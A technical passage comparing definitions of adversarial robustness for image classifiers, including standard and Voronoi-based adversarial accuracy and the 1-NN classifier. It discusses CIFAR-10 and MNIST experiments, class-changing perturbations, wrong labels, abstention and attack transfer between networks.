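Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, test the 1-NN classifier itself, which has a perfect VAA on its own training data. They first prove that if a new image's nearest training image of another class is more than $\delta$ farther away than its nearest one of the right class, 1-NN classifies it correctly under any Euclidean perturbation smaller than $\delta/2$. This holds because a perturbation of size $s$ can bring the wrong class closer by at most $s$ and move the right class away by at most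 $s$, so the gap shrinks by at most $2s$. For example, if the two distances are 12 and 8, 1-NN is correct for any perturbation smaller than 2.

They also prove, as *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* does, that 1-NN becomes robust on new images if the classes are separated and the training data grow without limit. With finite data, the guarantee depends on how many test images have a close enough neighbour of the right class.

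Hagai and Weiss split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class tasks, such as dog or frog. They compared 1-NN with TRADES at the usual $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255, which they had also used to train TRADES, and at a Euclidean radius of 1.74. The table gives average accuracy on test images. The last row follows from the equal size of the two classes and is not from their study.

| Classifier | Clean | $l_\infty$, 8/255 | $l_2$, 1.74 |
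|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.2% | 58.5% | 14.1% |
| TRADES, best settings for each task | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| TRADES, trained on both kinds of perturbation | 94.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| Same class for every image | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Hagai and Weiss conclude that adversarial training is still less robust than 1-NN, because it protects only against the perturbations used in training. In the Euclidean test, 1-NN clearly outperforms TRADES. But it is only three points better than a classifier that ignores the image, and its clean accuracy of 75.1% is poor for a two-class problem.

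Their claim that the Euclidean perturbations differ only slightly from those in training is also doubtful. A radius of 1.74 is about three and a half times the leaderboard's Euclidean radius. The ball contains every perturbation allowed by the $l_\infty$ test and many others, including turning a black pixel white, a change of size $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Training on both kinds of perturbation raised the Euclidean result by less than a point over the best settings for each task, so the unfamiliar type of perturbation cannot be the whole explanation.

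The MNIST results need more caution. Hagai and Weiss allowed $l_\infty$ changes of 0.3 and Euclidean changes of 8.4, and the Euclidean ball again contains the $l_\infty$ ball. A classifier's exact robust accuracy on the same images therefore cannot be higher in the Euclidean test. Yet they report 85.4% for 1-NN in the Euclidean test and 79.4% in the $l_\infty$ test, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from different images. A Euclidean change of 8.4 can also turn 70 pixels from black to white, which could draw a new stroke through a digit.

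In a second experiment, Hagai and Weiss tested all 69 CIFAR-10 networks then on the $l_\infty$ track of RobustBench. At the Euclidean radius of 1.74, 1-NN was more robust than almost all of them. One network that they examined more closely had less than 5% accuracy in this test, while a classifier that always returned the same class would have 10%, because the ten classes are equally common. On test images at the $l_\infty$ radius used in training, the networks were much more robust. Hagai and Weiss do not recommend 1-NN on raw pixels for practical use, because its accuracy is too low.

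In all 45 CIFAR-10 tasks, 1-NN had 100% robust accuracy on the training images in both tests, so every input within these radii of a training image has a nearest neighbour with the same label as that image. SAA and the nearest-neighbour rule therefore require the same labels for these inputs, and no experiment on these images at these radii can show which rule is better. The two rules do conflict on similar tasks from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, where 1-NN failed on an average of 4% of training images at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.3.

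A perfect score on training data can also be a poor guide to performance on new images. 1-NN has a perfect SAA on the CIFAR-10 training images at 8/255 and a perfect VAA at every radius, but it misclassifies a quarter of the test images even without an attack.

### The most robust CIFAR-10 networks

The leading network on the $l_\infty$ track of RobustBench uses neither Voronoi regions nor nearest neighbours. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the underlying network on hundreds of millions of generated images with a fixed radius of 8/255. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then added a step before each of the network's activation functions. If an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the step replaces it with that average, so small changes near the average have no effect. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and left clean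 accuracy almost unchanged.

Bunzel found in July 2026 that this network still led the track and that the leaderboard listed no models from after 2024. The network's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary network.

Some recent work uses distances again, but measures them between a network's internal features instead of between images. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) reduces the overlap between an image's features and those of its nearest neighbours from other classes. It reports results competitive with leading training methods.

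In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the last layer of existing robust networks with one that chooses the class whose prototype is nearest in feature space. Each class's prototype combines the average features of its training images with the average features of the images in the current batch that the original last layer assigns to that class. The prediction for one image can therefore depend on the other images in its batch.

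For the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The 76.4% is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's 75.28%, because Wang used a different set of attacks. The new layer's output can change abruptly, which makes gradients unreliable. Wang therefore attacked smoother substitute models and added an attack that needs no gradients, but a better attack might still lower the robust accuracy.

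None of these networks is close to the limit that Bartoldson and colleagues predict for current methods, which is about 90% even with unlimited data. They estimate that reaching it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the time.

They attribute the remaining 10% to attacked images that no longer fit their labels. When they left out the 727 images that their judges rejected, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. Changing what counts as an error in this way added more than three times as many points as MeanSparse did.

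VAA would not remove these 727 cases. CIFAR-10 test images are so far from the training images of other classes that a test image changed by at most 8/255 is still closer to its original than to any of those training images, even if a person now sees a different object in it.

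## Failure cases of both kinds of definition

On MNIST, the usual tests allow perturbations large enough to turn one digit into another, and two sets of experiments have measured how often this happens.

### Perturbations that change the class

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for invariance-based adversarial examples. These are perturbed inputs whose true class has changed while the classifier's output has not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define them by three conditions on a correctly classified input $x$:

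$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \notin \{O(x), \bot\}, \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $O$ is an oracle, in practice a group of people, and $\bot$ is its answer for an input that fits no class. Without the size limit, the definition would be trivial, because any unmodified 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would be an invariance-based example for every 8.

A simple case is a network that thresholds every pixel to black or white at 0.5 before it classifies the image. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so an $l_\infty$ change of 0.4 rarely affects this network, and its SAA is high. But an attacker can take a 1 and add the missing strokes of a 4 at a brightness of 0.4. A person sees a faint 4, but the network removes the new strokes and still returns 1, which SAA counts as correct.

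To find such images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues searched the training set for the closest image of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. For $l_\infty$, they changed each pixel's value towards its value in that image by at most 0.3 or 0.4. For $l_0$, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only the clusters needed for a convincing new digit, which changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One team member also edited 50 images by hand.

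Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

| Perturbation | Images with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| $l_0$, automatic | 55% |
| $l_\infty$ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| $l_\infty$ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| $l_\infty$ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| $l_\infty$ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Some of these figures are probably a little too high. Tramèr and colleagues report that of the 100 $l_0$ images, 55 got a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 had no agreed label, which adds up to 107. In the text of the earlier paper, Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 instead of 55 for $l_0$, and 14 instead of 21 for $l_\infty$ at 0.3. The higher figures may count every image for which a new digit received the most votes.

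One network has a mathematical proof that its accuracy on the test set is at least 87% under any $l_\infty$ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic images at that radius, it returned the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched the human labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, but it is about SAA, which counts the original label as correct even when the perturbed image shows another digit.

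It is less certain how much robust training adds to the problem. On the automatic images at 0.3 that had changed class, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained by the method of Madry and colleagues never did. But there were only about 21 such images, so 33% is seven images. In the 2019 experiments, the undefended network also got none right. Better evidence comes from networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people on the changed images.

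Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the fault, because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the data set contains almost no images like the altered ones. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the robust networks agree with people more often, though still less often than the undefended network.

Kim and Malde claim that their genuine adversarial accuracy does not favour classifiers with invariance-based examples, because it ignores perturbations that change the 1-NN classifier's prediction. This helps only if the 1-NN prediction changes when the true class does, and in these experiments it does not. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST test images are at least 0.812 from the training images of other classes in $l_\infty$, so after a change of at most 0.4 they are still closer to their originals than to any training image of another class. If $X$ contains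 the training images and the attacked original, VAA requires the classifier to predict the original digit for every $l_\infty$ image in the table, including the 88%.

Euclidean distance does not solve this either. Suppose the attacker adds 40 pixels of new stroke at brightness 0.45 to an image of a 1. The altered image is $0.45\sqrt{40} \approx 2.8$ from the original, and would be $0.55\sqrt{40} \approx 3.5$ from a 4 in the data set that was identical except for having those strokes in full white. VAA would require the label 4 only if the strokes were more than half as bright as white and the data contained such a close match.

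A human reference recognises the new digit, so the definition of Suggala and colleagues excludes the perturbation. The definition then neither rewards nor penalises the wrong answer, so a classifier that still labels the 4 as a 1 has the same adversarial risk as one that labels it as a 4. Only the exact-in-the-ball definition counts the label 1 as an error. If the reference is a robust network, it may miss the change, and the definition of Suggala and colleagues then requires the original label, as SAA does.

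The two-sphere example of Jacobsen and colleagues shows why a test for changed predictions finds only some of a classifier's errors. Inputs in 500 dimensions lie on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier estimates the radius while ignoring ten coordinates. An attacker can keep a point on the outer sphere while enlarging its ignored coordinates and shrinking the others, so that the prediction wrongly changes to the inner sphere. An attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by enlarging only the ignored coordinates, and the prediction wrongly stays the same. This move has a length of about 0.70 for a typical point. Both errors occur because the classifier ignores the ten coordinates, but a definition that uses a human or Bayes reference as Suggala and colleagues propose would count only the first.

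A metric good enough to remove the problem may be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues call a metric aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Under such a metric, 1-NN would be perfect with a single example per class, so they conclude that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task. VAA needs less, because it only requires the nearest data point to have the right label. Even so, a metric for natural images would have to give different distances to some changes of the same Euclidean size. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple through a change of Euclidean size 19, while random noise of the same size was barely visible.

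### A wrong label in the data

Suppose the points 0, 1 and 2 on a number line all belong to class A, but the data set records 1 as class B. The correct classifier returns A everywhere, but 1-NN wrongly returns B between 0.5 and 1.5.

| Classifier | SAA at $\epsilon = 0.4$ | SAA at $\epsilon = 0.6$ | VAA at any radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for every input (correct) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1-NN | 1 | 0 | 1 |

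VAA is higher for the wrong classifier at every radius, and so is SAA at radius 0.4. At 0.6, SAA is higher for the correct classifier, but only because the balls overlap and the two correct labels outnumber the wrong one. If two of the three labels were wrong, the same effect would make SAA higher for the wrong classifier.

Even a perfect reference does not fully solve this. Let $g$ return A everywhere and take the combined risk $R + R_{\text{adv}}$ of Suggala and colleagues, with the ordinary risk $R$ computed from the recorded labels. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, the correct classifier has a combined risk of 1/3, because its label at 1 differs from the recorded one, and 1-NN has a combined risk of zero. At $\epsilon = 0.6$, an attacker can move 0 and 2 into the mislabelled interval, which raises the combined risk of 1-NN to 2/3. To rank the classifiers correctly at both radii, the evaluator has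 to use $g$'s labels instead of the recorded ones in $R$ as well. A reference trained on the same records might reproduce their wrong labels, since large networks can memorise them.

In other cases there is no single right label to record. Kim and Malde show that their assumption of one class per input can fail, using three pairs of MNIST images that have different labels but are hard to tell apart. The Euclidean distances within the pairs are 2.399, 3.100 and 3.131. At a radius of 2, which researchers have used to train robust MNIST networks, the balls around the two images in each pair overlap, and SAA requires both digits for any image in the overlap. VAA puts the boundary between the digits halfway between the two images, where a person could not say which digit is right. SCORE, the definition by Pang and colleagues that compares probabilities, would allow a classifier to give each digit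 a probability of about one half at that boundary, but an evaluator would have to estimate the true probabilities, for example by asking many people.

### Too few data near the boundary

Even with correct labels, a 1-nearest-neighbour (1-NN) classifier can misclassify inputs if the data leave a large gap between the classes. Suppose the true boundary in the three-point data set (class A at 0 and 1, class B at 3) is at 1.2. The 1-NN classifier switches from A to B at 2, so it misclassifies every input between 1.2 and 2.

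At $\epsilon = 1.5$, VAA is 2/3 for the perfect classifier and 1 for 1-NN, while SAA is 1/3 for both. Reducing the radius to 0.3 does not help much, since both VAA and SAA are then 2/3 for the perfect classifier and 1 for 1-NN. Both classifiers score 1 only at radii below 0.2, where neither measure tests the disputed interval.

A reference with the true boundary correctly ranks the perfect classifier above 1-NN. At $\epsilon = 1.5$, the perfect classifier has an adversarial risk of zero under the definition of Suggala and colleagues. The risk of 1-NN is 1/3, because an attacker can move the point at 3 to 1.8, where the reference returns B and 1-NN returns A. The three data points don't show that the boundary is at 1.2, so this information must come from another source, such as a person who has seen thousands of digits or a model trained on a much larger collection.

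Adding one data point can be enough to correct VAA. A class B point at 1.4 would move the edge between the classes to exactly 1.2, and the perfect classifier would then score 1. The right position for the point is easy to see in this example, but in 3,072 dimensions the true boundary can pass through far too many gaps between data points for anyone to fill.

### Inputs far from all data

At large radii, VAA requires a class even for random noise, which no person would label as a digit. Suppose the brightness of each pixel is random and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The expected squared difference from a training pixel of brightness $p$ is

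$$\tfrac{1}{12} + \left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2,$$

which is smallest when $p$ is one half. Under Euclidean distance, VAA therefore tends to give noise the label of a training image with many grey pixels, such as a digit with blurred strokes. Such an image is roughly 15 away from the noise, so the requirement affects the global score but not scores at ordinary radii.

The oracle of Tramèr and colleagues can label an image as belonging to no class, but the classifiers they test cannot. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that can output "don't know". In the paper's model, a tiny change to an image can move its internal features any distance, but only in a random direction that the attacker does not choose. The true class stays the same because the image itself has hardly changed.

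Any classifier that must choose a class at every point provably has at least one vulnerable class. For almost every input in that class, nearly half of random directions eventually lead to a wrong answer. The proof uses a ball in feature space so large that centring it on any typical input barely changes which points it contains. At least one class fills no more than half of this ball, so a random point in the ball has at least a one-half probability of being in another class.

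1-NN is vulnerable in this way even though its global VAA is 1. The theorem requires the original label at any distance, while VAA switches to the label of the nearest data point. In the situation Balcan and colleagues describe, the original label is the right one, so a VAA computed from distances between such features would require the classifier to give wrong answers.

They return the nearest neighbour's label only if that neighbour is closer than a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise abstain. An attacker then has to move the input to within $\tau$ of a data point from another class. If that point is $10\tau$ from the input, about 6% of random lines through the input pass within $\tau$ of it in two dimensions, and about 0.5% do in three. Each further dimension reduces the share by more than a factor of ten.

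VAA, as Kim and colleagues define it, would penalise this abstention. In the three-point data set with $\tau = 0.8$, the classifier answers only between −0.8 and 1.8 and between 2.2 and 3.8. Its VAA is 1 at $\epsilon = 0.7$ but 0 at $\epsilon = 1.5$, because each of the three regions then contains inputs on which the classifier abstains.

Balcan and colleagues count only wrong answers as errors, and under that rule the same classifier would score 1 at every radius. A classifier that answers only within 0.001 of a data point would also score 1, so an evaluator also has to report how often the classifier abstains. Lowering $\tau$ reduces errors but increases abstentions. One could require an answer close to the data and accept "don't know" farther away, but someone would have to choose that distance. A classifier that can abstain can also still be wrong where data are sparse. For example, with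 the true boundary at 1.2, the classifier with $\tau = 0.8$ is wrong between 1.2 and 1.8.

### Errors shared by the classifier and the reference

The same perturbation can cause errors in both the classifier and the reference model. Suppose the true boundary in the three-point data set is at 2. A classifier $f$ is right everywhere except between 1.2 and 1.4, where it returns B. The reference $g$ also wrongly returns B between 1.1 and 1.5.

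At $\epsilon = 0.5$, an attacker can move the data point 1 to 1.3 and cause a real error. But the output of $g$ also changes there, so the definition of Suggala and colleagues excludes the perturbation. No other allowed input fools $f$, so $f$ has zero adversarial risk and counts as fully robust. SAA and VAA both correctly count the error and give $f$ a score of 2/3.

The exact-in-the-ball definition also fails if $g$'s outputs are used as the true classes. It misses $f$'s error at 1.3, where both models return B, and counts $f$ as wrong at 1.15, where only $g$ is wrong.

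Neural networks often make the same errors, so attackers can make adversarial examples on a model they can inspect and use them against one they cannot. Researchers call this transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compares many such attacks. A basic attack on four convolutional networks at once succeeded against those four more than 99% of the time. The same images fooled four transformers, a different kind of network not used in the attack, between 32% and 68% of the time. If $f$ were one of the convolutional networks and $g$ one of the transformers, the definition would exclude up to about two thirds of these successful attacks.

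How the reference model was trained matters. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with standard versions. They attacked small networks with an $l_\infty$ radius of 16/255 and tested larger networks on the resulting images. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy, so a low figure means the errors transferred well.

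| Attack made on | Standard networks tested | Robust networks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Standard networks | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robust networks | 26.58% | 13.16% |

If $f$ and the reference are both robust networks, they are especially likely to fail together, and an evaluator might naturally choose a robust reference. The lower clean accuracy of robust networks cannot explain the 13.16%, because networks of the same kind reached 48.09% on images from the other attack.

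These figures do not directly measure error in the robustness score, because a further search might find a perturbation that fools $f$ but not $g$. Awad and colleagues did not run such a search.

Some of the images that the definition discards may also have truly changed class, in which case it is right to exclude them. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, and earlier work that used a robust network to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another at 32/255. Transfer rates alone cannot distinguish a shared mistake from a real change of class, so people have to label the images. Asking whether an image looks altered is not enough, because a person can notice a change and still see the same object. For example, a test in *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation, could not establish that images from an attack designed to transfer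 were indistinguishable from real ones, but that result does not show that the images changed class.

Human labels are hard to get for some tasks, such as deepfake detection, because people often cannot tell a good deepfake from a real photograph. The obvious reference for a deepfake detector would then be another detector. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studies how attacks carry over between detectors with different architectures and training data. An evaluator would need this information to choose a reference detector.

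VAA with a simple metric avoids shared errors of this kind at benchmark radii. On the CIFAR-10 training images, no perturbation of up to 8/255 changes the 1-NN prediction, so no mistake by $f$ goes uncounted because 1-NN makes the same one. A learned metric can reintroduce shared errors if a perturbation that fools $f$ also fools the network that measures distance.

The table compares the three approaches on each hard case. The middle column assumes the definition of Suggala and colleagues with an imperfect reference.

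| Hard case | SAA | Approximate reference model | VAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class changes inside the ball | requires the old class | excludes the input if the reference notices the change, so a classifier that misses it is not penalised | requires the old class until a data point of the new class is nearer |
| Wrong label in the data | requires the wrong label throughout the ball | can be right if the reference overrules the record | requires the wrong label in the part of the ball inside the cell |
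| No data near the true boundary | can penalise the perfect classifier | can be right if the reference learned the boundary from other data | can penalise the perfect classifier and give 1-NN a full score |
| Input far from all data | does not test it at small radii | depends on an answer that may be arbitrary | requires an arbitrary class at large radii |
| Perturbation fools both classifier and reference | counts the error | misses the error | counts the error if the nearest data point has the right label |
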